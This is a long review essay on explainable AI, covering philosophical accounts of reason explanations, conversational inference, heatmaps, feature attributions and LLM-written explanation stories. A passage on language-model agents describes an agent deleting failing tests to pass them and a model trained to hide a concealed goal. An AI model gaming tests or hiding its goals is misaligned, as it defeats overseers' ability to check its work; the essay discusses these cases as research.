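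One of their examples shows why the role matters. April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university, and the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. That counterfactual is true, but it doesn't show how the bribe affected the recommendation. Suppose a Yale degree is worth 2 points. One system might give no points for a degree obtained by bribery. Another might give the 2 points and then subtract 2 for dishonesty. April gets 0 from both, and would have got 2 from both without the bribe. But if a mother's bribe failed and her daughter went elsewhere, the first system would subtract nothing, while the second would still subtract 2. A manager might well accept the first policy and reject the second.

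So Herbert needs to know what role each fact played and how much weight it had, which Zerilli's list of beliefs left out. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a way to compute how much weight each reason has in a neural network. A statement about a fact's role and weight can be right or wrong about the system, whether or not we call the fact one of the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues admit that a network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one that people can't find or understand. They suggest imitating such a network, much as LIME does, with a simpler model whose reasons people can identify. But they want explanations to mention only information that contributed to the output, so someone would still have to test the simpler model's reasons on the original network.

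Some of the same philosophers have since made a stronger claim. In an abstract for the 2026 Utrecht University workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and Timo Speith argue that explanations citing an AI system's reasons can be faithful rather than "mere convenient fictions".

### Graff's conditions for having reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the arguments of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues. Philosophers have two main families of theories about what it takes to explain something by an agent's reasons, and Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't satisfy either.

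On causal theories, reasons depend on inner states that cause or dispose an agent to act. The agent must also have a *normative attitude*, which means it takes something to count in favour of the action. A thermostat turns on the heating when a room is cold, but it doesn't regard the cold as a good reason for heating. A neural network that scores parole risk has states that raise the score when an offence is serious, but Graff finds it unclear how such states could amount to taking seriousness as a reason *for* a high score.

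Baum and colleagues define motivating reasons without this condition. This part of the dispute is therefore largely about what should count as a reason. Both sides could agree on which information changed the output.

On interpretative theories, a reason explanation makes sense of a decision from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff derives three conditions from this:

- The explanation must show the decision in a positive light from that perspective.
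- Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions accurately, such as why the decision-maker thinks age should matter.
- The decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.

A parole board member could explain a decision by talking about protecting victims or giving young offenders another chance, but questions about the network's decision soon lead back to correlations in its training data.

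Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people affected by AI decisions want to know why an outcome is right as well as how it came about. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, observes that people's motives for demanding explanations often call for information about reasons, which automated systems can hardly provide.

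The people who use the system can provide some of the reasons for its decisions. If the bank writes that its model "was concerned about your debt", Ana may try to reassure the model, although it has no concerns. The bank could instead write that the model subtracts points for debt, and that it chose this model because people with large debts default more often. Ana then knows what the model did and that she can question the bank about whether it was fair. This works less well if the model relies on a pattern that nobody at the bank knows about.

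Graff warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead to overreliance. This is plausible, because a loan officer who refuses people over their debts would probably notice that a debt of $30 million on Ana's form was a typing error, and someone told that a model refused her for the same reason might expect the model to notice too. Consistent with this, Gyevnar and colleagues found that the more people thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, the more they felt it helped them judge when to trust the car, though people can learn little about how the car handles snow from a sentence about letting pedestrians cross. But these were ratings, and the study didn't test whether anyone trusted the car when they shouldn't have.

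### Language-model agents

Zerilli's arguments are about classifiers, and Baum and colleagues focus on systems that make recommendations. Graff's conditions apply differently to a language-model agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

When a user asks an agent to fix a program so that all the tests pass, the agent may try a second repair if the first fails, and then a third, much as Romeo would have looked for a way past the wall. This persistence makes it easier to attribute a recognisable concern to the agent than to a parole network, which just produces a score. The intentional stance also saves effort here, because "it is trying to make the tests pass" predicts the agent's behaviour in many situations that nobody could list in advance.

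The agent can also answer questions about why it did something, and can usually make its choice look good. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 was fluent but apparently wrong. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) warns that mistaking a language model's after-the-fact rationalisation for its actual reasoning can lead to misplaced trust.

It is harder to tell whether an agent has normative attitudes. The agent can write that one option is better than another, but on a causal theory it would also need an inner state that amounts to preferring that option and leads it to choose it, and good behaviour alone doesn't show that it has such a state.

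In the 2026 dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff argues that no current or foreseeable AI system has *moral* reasons, because such systems don't share our "form of life". Even if that is right, it doesn't count against the intentional stance, because we can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, although it has no moral reasons.

Explanations by purpose can be wrong, however, even when they fit everything an agent has done so far. "It wants to fix the program" and "It wants the tests to pass" predict the same behaviour when repairing the program is the easiest way to pass the tests. To tell the two explanations apart, a developer could set a task in which deleting the failing tests is easier than repairing the program. An agent that deletes them was probably not trying to fix the program.

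This method can fail when a model deceives people. Zerilli could assume that classifiers don't, but that assumption is unsafe for language models. The version of Claude that Anthropic trained to pursue a concealed goal tended not to disclose it in conversation. A model with a goal like that might behave as expected in every test its developers thought of, and they would then need evidence from its internals to find out what it was trying to do.

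## Conversation and what recipients infer

An explanation can mislead people even when it is entirely true and nobody is hiding anything. People infer more than the literal content because they expect the explainer to follow the ordinary rules of conversation. A program that generates explanations may not follow those rules, and its readers usually don't know that.

### Grice's maxims and Hilton's model

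In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation is cooperative, and that listeners expect four things of a cooperative speaker. He called them maxims:

- *Quality*: don't assert what you believe is false or have no good evidence for.
- *Quantity*: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly.

The maxims allow speakers to convey things without saying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* repeats one of Grice's examples, in which a driver mentions being low on petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a station around the corner. That reply would be pointless if the station were closed, so the driver assumes it is open. If the passer-by knew it was closed, the reply would be true but would still mislead the driver.

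In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, Hilton (1991) argues that a good explanation satisfies Grice's four maxims. Miller describes the model as having two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, then presents the result to fill a gap in the listener's knowledge. The explainer can do the first stage alone, but the second depends on what the listener already knows. For example, "Because the spaceship was launched in cold weather" is a true explanation of the *Challenger* disaster. It will inform an engineer who knows that cold stiffens rubber seals, but puzzle someone who knows nothing about rockets.

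People adjust to their listeners in this way without being asked. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to someone who supposedly already knew about either George or the circumstances of the fight. Participants tended to mention whichever cause they thought the listener didn't know about.

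### What listeners work out for themselves

If speakers choose causes in predictable ways, listeners can infer more from the choice than the speaker states. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give an example in *Inference From Explanation*. Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She is good at one and bad at the other, but her flatmate has forgotten which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate will probably guess that anatomy was her weak subject.

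The researchers tested such guesses on 154 people. Some watched films of two billiard balls, one of which was much less likely than the other to get past a barrier. Others watched two employees set off an alarm by entering an office, one of them against the boss's orders. When the outcome required both causes, 89% of participants explained it by citing the abnormal cause (the unlikely ball or the disobedient employee). When either cause was enough, only 32% did.

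Participants then read someone else's explanation of a similar scene and judged whether the cause it mentioned was abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainly abnormal, they averaged 85 when both causes had been necessary and 41 when either was enough. Their guesses closely followed the explanations they would have given themselves. In a second experiment, people who knew which cause was abnormal used the explanation to infer whether both causes had been necessary.

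These inferences are sensible when the speaker is human. But suppose a doctor reads that a network predicted a high-grade tumour "because of the enhancement", and knows that enhancement is the rarer of the two signs on the scan. The doctor might infer that the network needed both signs. If a program wrote the caption by naming whichever region scored highest, the wording is no evidence that the network needed both.

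Small changes in wording also affect what people infer. Hilton describes an experiment by Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford on sentences about politicians going to a party. People completed "A few of them went because..." with reasons for going, and "Few of them went because..." with reasons for staying away. "A few applicants with your debt get loans" and "Few applicants with your debt get loans" could both be true of Ana's bank, but the first is more likely to make her wonder how those applicants got their loans.

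People's inferences from an explanation also depend on who seems to be giving it. Miller describes a study in which people read an account of a car accident that contained false assumptions. They later remembered these assumptions as facts if the account came from a bystander, but not if it came from the driver. A bank's software may seem more like the bystander, although the bank decides what the software displays.

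### A highlight that is true but misleading

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* shows how such inferences go wrong when a program highlights words. It examines classifiers with two parts. A *selector* picks some words from the text, and a *predictor* uses them to choose the label. Because the predictor receives only those words, researchers usually call these highlights faithful.

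Suppose such a system classifies the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." It wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed". A reader will probably conclude that the system gave too much weight to one mildly critical word.

In the case Jacovi and Goldberg imagine, however, the label depended on "Iran". The selector had learned that reviews mentioning Iran were often negative, and changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the label positive. But its developers had trained it to select the words people highlight, and people avoid giving a country as their reason for disliking a film. So it chose a negative label because of "Iran" but sent the predictor "disappointed", which was enough to produce the same label.

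The predictor saw only "disappointed". But the reader applies the maxim of quantity and wrongly infers that "Iran" did not decide the matter, because a cooperative person who knew that it had would have mentioned it.

Readers attribute human-like intentions to whatever produced a highlight, which Jacovi and Goldberg call *social attribution*. A person who highlights words may be summarising the text before deciding, in which case the words should contain everything needed for the decision. Or they may have already decided and be marking their evidence. The two-part classifier guarantees neither kind of highlight. Its selector may compute a decision before it selects any words, in which case the highlight is not an impartial summary, and the selected words may not be the evidence on which that decision was based.

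The predictor might learn to use the positions of the highlighted words and ignore the words themselves. For example, a selector could highlight the beginning of a text for one label and the end for another. To see whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg used only the positions of the highlights to predict the labels that three real systems gave to news articles. They were right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four topics. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions. Articles on different topics may have their most informative words in different places.

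Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor first labels the whole text, then the selector picks some words, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label when it sees only those words. The highlight is then evidence for a decision already made, as a reader would assume. They want designers to start from that assumption and build a system that makes it true, because designers can control how a system works but not what readers assume.

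This only partly solves the problem with the film review. A predictor might label the full review negative because of "Iran" and also give a negative label to "disappointed" alone. Highlighting "disappointed" would then pass the check, and the reader would still conclude that "Iran" made no difference. The method guarantees that the highlighted words support the label, but its designers do not claim it finds all the evidence. Readers need to be told this, because a person explaining the label would normally mention the main cause.

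### Explanations that hold up on new cases

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022), Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues judge an explanation by the recipient's *mental model*, the picture of the system that the recipient forms and uses to predict what it will do next. The explanation succeeds if this picture is coherent, meaning that the system's further behaviour doesn't contradict it. On this view, faithfulness is useful but not necessary.

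The paper's main example is a driverless car that hits a wall. Debris on the camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, so the car was going too fast when it hit a bump that the software hadn't detected. A full explanation has four parts:

- what affected the software's representation of the road (the debris)
- the representation itself (a 50 km/h limit)
- any cause that affected the outcome but not the representation (the bump)
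- a contrast (with a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly)

When an explanation leaves out one of these parts, recipients supply it themselves. Suppose a classifier labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as a positive restaurant review and highlights "Mexican". One reader might think the model responded to a nationality and expect "Indian" to affect the label. Another might think it responded to a type of food and expect "fish" to affect the label. The highlight supports both readings, so at least one reader may wrongly predict how the model will label the next review.

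An explanation that names what the model represents can also mislead. Another method might report that a network classified a cat as a carnivore because it detected whiskers. Anyone who looks at the picture will assume the network detected the cat's whiskers, when it may have mistaken long grass for whiskers. They would discover the error only when the network classified a tortoise in long grass as a carnivore.

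Coherence is an unreliable standard because it depends on which cases people happen to see. A reader who attributes the film label to "disappointed" could read thousands of reviews without finding a contradiction if hardly any mention Iran. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can search for contradictions only for so long, and count an explanation as correct enough if a sufficient search finds none. But the search is of little use unless it includes cases where the likely misreading and the model's real behaviour lead to different outputs. Choosing those cases requires some knowledge of the real behaviour, so whoever chooses them still needs a faithful account, even if the recipient never sees it.

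### Predicting how people read a heatmap

It also requires knowing how people are likely to misread an explanation. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose a formula for this in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They assume that people expect an AI to make the decisions they would make themselves. When people see a heatmap, they compare it with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and move towards the answer that matches better.

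Let *c* be a possible label, *e* the AI's heatmap and *h* the heatmap that the person would draw for *c*. The person's belief that the AI chose *c* is then

*P*(*c* | *e*) = *p*(*e* | *c*) *P*(*c*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′) *P*(*c*′)

where *P*(*c*) is their belief before seeing the heatmap and the sum runs over all the possible labels *c*′. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. The new part is the term for how well the heatmap fits a label:

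*p*(*e* | *c*) = *λ* exp[−*λ*(1 − sim(*e*, *h*))]

sim(*e*, *h*) = Σ *e*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / (√Σ *e*ᵢ² × √Σ *h*ᵢ²)

Here *e*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the scores of pixel *i* in the two heatmaps. The similarity is 1 if the heatmaps highlight the same pixels in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. The parameter *λ* determines how strongly people react to differences in similarity, and is the only one the researchers fitted.

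Suppose a photograph shows a toaster beside a quill pen, and a viewer is 70% sure that the AI labelled it "toaster" and 30% sure it chose "quill". The viewer would justify either label by highlighting only that object. The AI's heatmap scores the toaster 0.6 and the quill 0.8. If we treat each object as one big pixel, the heatmap's similarities to the viewer's two highlights are also 0.6 and 0.8. With *λ* = 5, the heatmap fits "quill" *e*¹ ≈ 2.7 times as well as "toaster", and the viewer's belief in "quill" rises from 30% to 54%. With *λ* = 10, it rises to 76%.

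Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs. A network had labelled 30 of them correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw each photograph with two labels and guessed which one the network had chosen. Forty-six people saw heatmaps and 41 did not. Other participants drew the regions they thought mattered for each label.

Without heatmaps, people expected the network to be right 73% of the time, although it had been right on only a third of the photographs. Heatmaps made their guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong, and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the heatmap than without it.

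Across the photographs, the theory's predicted accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. Some of that fit comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from the guesses of people who saw no heatmap. But the full theory predicted responses significantly better than the starting beliefs alone. It also did better than a version that added up the differences between pixels.

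The theory explains why the heatmap of the bee that a model mistook for a fly was unhelpful. Most people would highlight the insect's body and eyes for either label, so the heatmap fits both equally well. Under the formula, it therefore leaves their belief unchanged, and they still expect the model to answer "bee". The formula does not depend on whether the heatmap is faithful, so even a perfectly faithful one can leave people with the wrong expectation.

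A designer could use the theory to find heatmaps that are likely to mislead before anyone relies on them. This currently requires people to draw their own heatmaps for every image, and the experiment tested only choices between two labels.

### How people use feature attributions

Tables of numbers call for a different kind of reasoning. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's output. In one task, the students used five attributes of a wine, such as its alcohol and pH, to guess whether the model had rated it as high or low quality.

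Some explanations gave *importance scores*, which show how strongly each attribute supported the model's prediction but not which prediction that was. Others gave *attributions*, which also show whether each attribute pointed towards high or low quality. Everyone who saw attributions added them up, at least roughly, and chose the label with the larger total. People who saw importance scores did several different things.

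Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger online experiment with 335 people and three datasets, on wine, forests and incomes. They inferred each person's strategy from that person's answers. The table gives the range across the three datasets for people who were shown importance scores.

| Strategy | What the person does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution sum | Guesses which label each attribute favours, then adds up the scores | 37–39% |
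| Salient features | Looks at the attributes with the highest scores and recalls similar cases | 18–37% |
| Sensitive features | Ignores the scores and watches the same few attributes every time | 22–35% |
| Importance categorisation | Ignores the attributes and looks for patterns in the scores | 3–7% |

The last strategy is a clear misreading. One student classed a wine as the first type whenever its vinegar taint scored higher than its alcohol, whatever the actual amounts were. The scores may have been accurate, but the model didn't use the student's rule.

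CoAX, the cognitive model, simulates these strategies with a simple account of memory. A simulated person recalls earlier cases and gives more weight to those that are similar or recent. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much. The strategy determines which attributes or scores the person remembers and compares.

The accuracy of simulated and real groups correlated at 0.988, and at 0.952 when the researchers separated the strategies in the income data. These correlations are less impressive than they look because the researchers set the simulation's parameters using the same people's answers, and averaging over groups hides individual mistakes.

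The results for individual answers are more modest. For people looking at attributions, CoAX typically assigned a probability of about 73% to the answer the person chose, compared with about 65% for the best of three standard machine-learning methods and 50% for a coin flip. For importance scores, the figures were about 68% for CoAX and 55% for the best alternative. CoAX has more adjustable parameters than the alternatives. On a measure that penalises these, two of the three alternatives beat it for attributions, though it stayed ahead for importance scores.

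Showing the direction of each score saves people from guessing it. But people can add up the attributions for one wine without learning how the model treats other wines. When the researchers took the attributions away, only 32–65% of people went on estimating and adding them. The rest went back to looking at a few of the wine's attributes. Still, people who had practised with either kind of explanation generally predicted better without it than people who had never seen one, so they had learned something about the model.

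### Testing beliefs as well as displays

Faithfulness therefore needs two tests. The usual one compares the display with the model, for example by deleting the highlighted words and checking whether the label changes. The other compares the recipient's belief with the model. A researcher could show someone the film review with "disappointed" highlighted and ask what the label would have been if the film had been about Hawaii. Anyone who answers "still negative" has a false belief, even though the predictor received only the highlighted word.

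Testing recipients' beliefs alone would not be enough. Jacovi and Goldberg's random punctuation highlights would pass, because users learn from them when to distrust the system. Some misreadings also happen because people skim and skip notes, not because the explanation is flawed. It would be fair to judge an explanation by what ordinary recipients come to believe when they pay reasonable attention. If many of them draw the same false conclusion, the designer should change the explanation, even if it is literally true.

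### Explaining in dialogue

Someone who hears the recipient's next question can often correct a false belief, which a printed explanation can't do. Ana didn't know that she needed to ask about her plan to reach the required income by changing jobs. If she had mentioned it to a good loan officer, the officer would have warned her that her years of employment would drop to zero.

Explanation in conversation is a joint activity. The explainer watches for signs of understanding and adjusts, while the recipient's questions help determine what needs explaining. Jacovi and colleagues treat a contradiction between someone's mental model and the system's behaviour as a reason to ask another question rather than as a failure.

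There is good evidence that such feedback matters when people give each other instructions. In a 2004 experiment by the psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych, one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who used recorded instructions, and so couldn't monitor each other at all, made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But building a Lego model is different from understanding an AI's decision, partly because the builder can see whether the pieces fit.

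*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach its users about itself in this way. Over a long conversation, the model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands and offer explanations without being asked, so that the user gradually forms a better mental model of it. In one example, a chess program works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. It then invents a name for a strategy that no human has described and sets puzzles that teach the strategy step by step.

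The examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues report no measured benefit over a single fixed explanation. They admit that any benefit would be hard to measure, because the user's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are alike. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) makes a related objection, that explanations that depend on the path of a conversation are hard to reproduce or compare with others. Kim and colleagues suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that other people can check. A simpler first experiment might give one group a conversation and another its written summary, then ask both to predict the model's behaviour on new cases.

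Unprompted explanations may also become annoying. Miller points out that people need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, so explaining every decision could distract them.

The more serious problem is that a model can explain a method very well and still be wrong about its own workings. If a user asked Claude follow-up questions about the sum, Claude could explain carrying with more examples at just the right level, and the user would become more confident in a false account of how Claude computed it. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and they recommend examining the internals when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's activations during the conversation and checking whether its explanations fit the results.

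*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat assistant that answers questions, asked in ordinary language, about a model the user uploads. One language model rephrases the question, the system passes it to a suitable interpretability tool, and the assistant presents the tool's output with an explanation. The answers then depend on measurements of the uploaded model instead of its own account of itself. But a language model still writes the explanation, and most users will read that more closely than the charts.

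## Satisfaction, understanding and better decisions

People who use a chat assistant to learn about a model may like its paragraphs much more than its charts. They may still be unable to predict what the model will do with another input, and may not make better decisions with the model's help. Researchers measure satisfaction by asking for ratings, understanding by asking people to predict the model's output, and decisions by counting correct answers, preferably separating the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a designer who collects only ratings may choose the wrong explanation.

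### Empty reasons

The best-known evidence that people accept poor explanations comes from an experiment at a photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked 120 people at a New York university if they could use the machine first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The request counted as a small favour if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

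| Request | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, take this to mean that people's standard for a good explanation is "shockingly low". They conclude that researchers need a better test of AI explanations than whether people accept them, and warn that a system can become trusted without being trustworthy.

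That is good advice, but the photocopier experiment is weak support for it. The empty reason made no difference to large favours, and each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points across small and large favours combined, with a standard error of 11. Valerie Folkes did not find the effect in similar experiments in 1985, although she changed the wording. The experimenters also never asked people what they thought of the reason. Some may have found it ridiculous and agreed anyway because the favour was so small.

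In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm".

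People trusted the app about equally with real and empty explanations, and mostly trusted it less with none. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of those who saw real explanations and two of those who saw none. The groups were too small for the difference between eight and six to be meaningful, but there is no sign that the empty explanations left people feeling uninformed.

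The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. However, the empty explanation promised that people would "reach the best result" by following the recommendation, so it wasn't entirely empty. The four who chose the salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the word "because" did.

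### The feeling of understanding

People also overrate their understanding of things they use every day. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each and read an expert's explanation. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

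*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work together. Someone who uses a language model every day could easily make the same mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they know information that they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

So people who rate their understanding of a model just after reading an explanation of it will probably overrate it. It would be better to have them explain the model in their own words before rating, or to skip the rating and have them predict some outputs. This matters at least as much for explanations of a model's internals as for simpler ones, because the illusion of understanding was strongest for mechanisms.

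### Irrelevant neuroscience

Talk of mechanisms can also make an explanation more attractive without improving it. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes a 2008 study in which the psychologist Deena Weisberg and her colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena. The good explanations gave a mechanism, while the bad ones just restated the finding. Half of each kind also included neuroscience that added nothing to the explanation.

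According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, non-experts rated explanations more highly when they contained neuroscience, especially if the explanations were bad. Experts thought the neuroscience made good explanations worse.

Adding neuroscience to an explanation also makes it longer, so *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested the effects of length and neuroscience separately on 322 people. Each made explanations more satisfying. In a second experiment, 255 people compared good explanations with bad ones. They usually picked the good one, but did so less often when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience.

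In 2016, the same three researchers reported a similar preference in other sciences, for example when they added irrelevant chemistry to an explanation in biology. Their abstract, reprinted on the linguistics blog Language Log, lists several successful repetitions of the neuroscience result. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) failed to reproduce the broader effect in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used identical materials. They suspect the effect is weaker than people thought and may be changing over time.

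Explanations of this kind are easy to write for AI models. "Claude answered 95 because features in its middle layers that represent the sum became active" seems to describe the model's internals, but unlike the account with two paths, it only restates in technical language that Claude worked out the sum. A reader who can't tell the difference might find both equally satisfying. Satisfaction may therefore be as poor a test of technical explanations as of human-sounding ones, though this is a guess, because nobody in these experiments read about AI.

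People may also reject a good model because its explanations look strange. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, however accurate it had been while they used it. A developer who honestly reports that a network relies on tissue outside the tumour might therefore lose users even if the network is usually right.

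### Turning scores into stories

If people find ordinary sentences easier, an obvious solution is to measure how much each input feature affected a model's prediction and have a language model write up the result. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, using SHAP, a popular feature attribution method that divides a model's score among the features of the input. They gave GPT-4 the SHAP values for a prediction and asked for a story of at most eight sentences.

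In a survey, 66 people without training in data science found the story a convincing interpretation of the prediction in 93.2% of cases. In another survey, 36 data scientists found the stories convincing in 77.8% of cases, but only 38.9% of them felt that the stories made them more confident in their own understanding. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions or went beyond the facts.

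They had a point, because GPT-4 was instructed to write a plausible story. One of the published examples describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house" when the data list the housing as rented. Another mentions a student's poor health and adds that it could be affecting their ability to focus. SHAP can show that the health score lowered the prediction, but not that the model represents anything about focus or that poor health made this student's marks worse. Readers can't tell which part of the sentence came from SHAP.

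*How good is my story?* (2024) proposes a partial check in which a second language model extracts the claims in each story and a program compares them with the SHAP values. The assumptions that the first model added need a different test, because they can't be checked against SHAP values.

Martens and colleagues also tested stories about photographs that a network had mislabelled. In one case the network labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might look like the trail of a missile launch. The 82 participants first wrote their own explanations, and in 75.4% of cases they found GPT-4's at least as convincing. When GPT-4 had to guess which part of the picture had affected the label, the figure was still 66.8%. Most of what made the stories convincing apparently didn't depend on information about how the network had responded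 to the change.

The best evidence for stories comes from a survey that tested understanding. Sixty-eight people took the role of a bank employee and answered each of four questions twice, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart. The table shows the share of correct answers, except for the last row, which shows how often people made the same decision as the model.

| Question | Story | Chart |
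|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reason for this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the model's decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Which credit decision would you make? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The largest difference is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 had to end every story with a summary, so people given a story already had the summary they were looking for. The second question is a better test of simulatability, and a 16-percentage-point improvement on it would be useful. But every question was about a different applicant, so some of the improvement may come from easier cases.

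The last row shows that people can understand a model's decision better without agreeing with it more. It doesn't measure whether people make good decisions, since agreeing with the model is a mistake when the model is wrong.

### Decisions with a model's help

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives lead to better decisions. They split 320 people into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether people in census data earned more than a certain amount, and the other four judged whether students would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, with either no explanation, a neutral one, a persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one, depending on the group. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each whether it was right.

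The explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.44), but people followed GPT-4o significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw none. An exploratory analysis suggests that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. About 30% of people did better than GPT-4o when they saw no explanation or a neutral one, compared with 23% when they saw either of the two persuasive kinds, though this difference wasn't significant.

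These results agree with a 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI advice improves people's decisions but that adding explanations does not improve them further. Most of the explanations in that analysis were lists of features or rules, which left open the possibility that fluent sentences would do better.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, did find an improvement. Their 240 participants each judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had already judged each car once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined judgement, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half also saw the two separate judgements. Independently of this, half saw explanations in ordinary sentences.

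Explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to 65% (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33). But people didn't become better at spotting errors. With explanations, they followed 74.6% of the correct advice instead of 69.9%, and rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice instead of 40.0%. The drop in rejections could be due to chance. Anyone who had copied GPT-5.1 without looking at the cars would have scored 75%, higher than any group's average.

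Showing the separate judgements had a clearer cost. People followed 74.7% of the correct advice instead of 69.8%, but rejected only 35.8% of the wrong advice instead of 41.9%. Because there were only two possible answers, we can work out what this does to accuracy. If *m* is the share of advice that is correct, then

accuracy = *m* × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − *m*) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

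With *m* = 0.75, accuracy changes by 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1, a gain of about 2.2 percentage points that was not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right only half the time, their accuracy would fall by 0.6 percentage points. A display that only increases reliance can therefore look helpful in an experiment with an accurate model.

Seeing the separate judgements changed people's behaviour only when the judgements agreed. For those cars, people rejected 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see the judgements. They seem to have taken agreement as a sign that the advice was right. But Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that GPT-5.1 was right equally often whether its judgements agreed or not. Both judgements also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

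### Explanations of puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result, although it first found that explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture in a pattern. They answered first alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing its explanation, which was either a heatmap or a few sentences. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% and then to 48.8%. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

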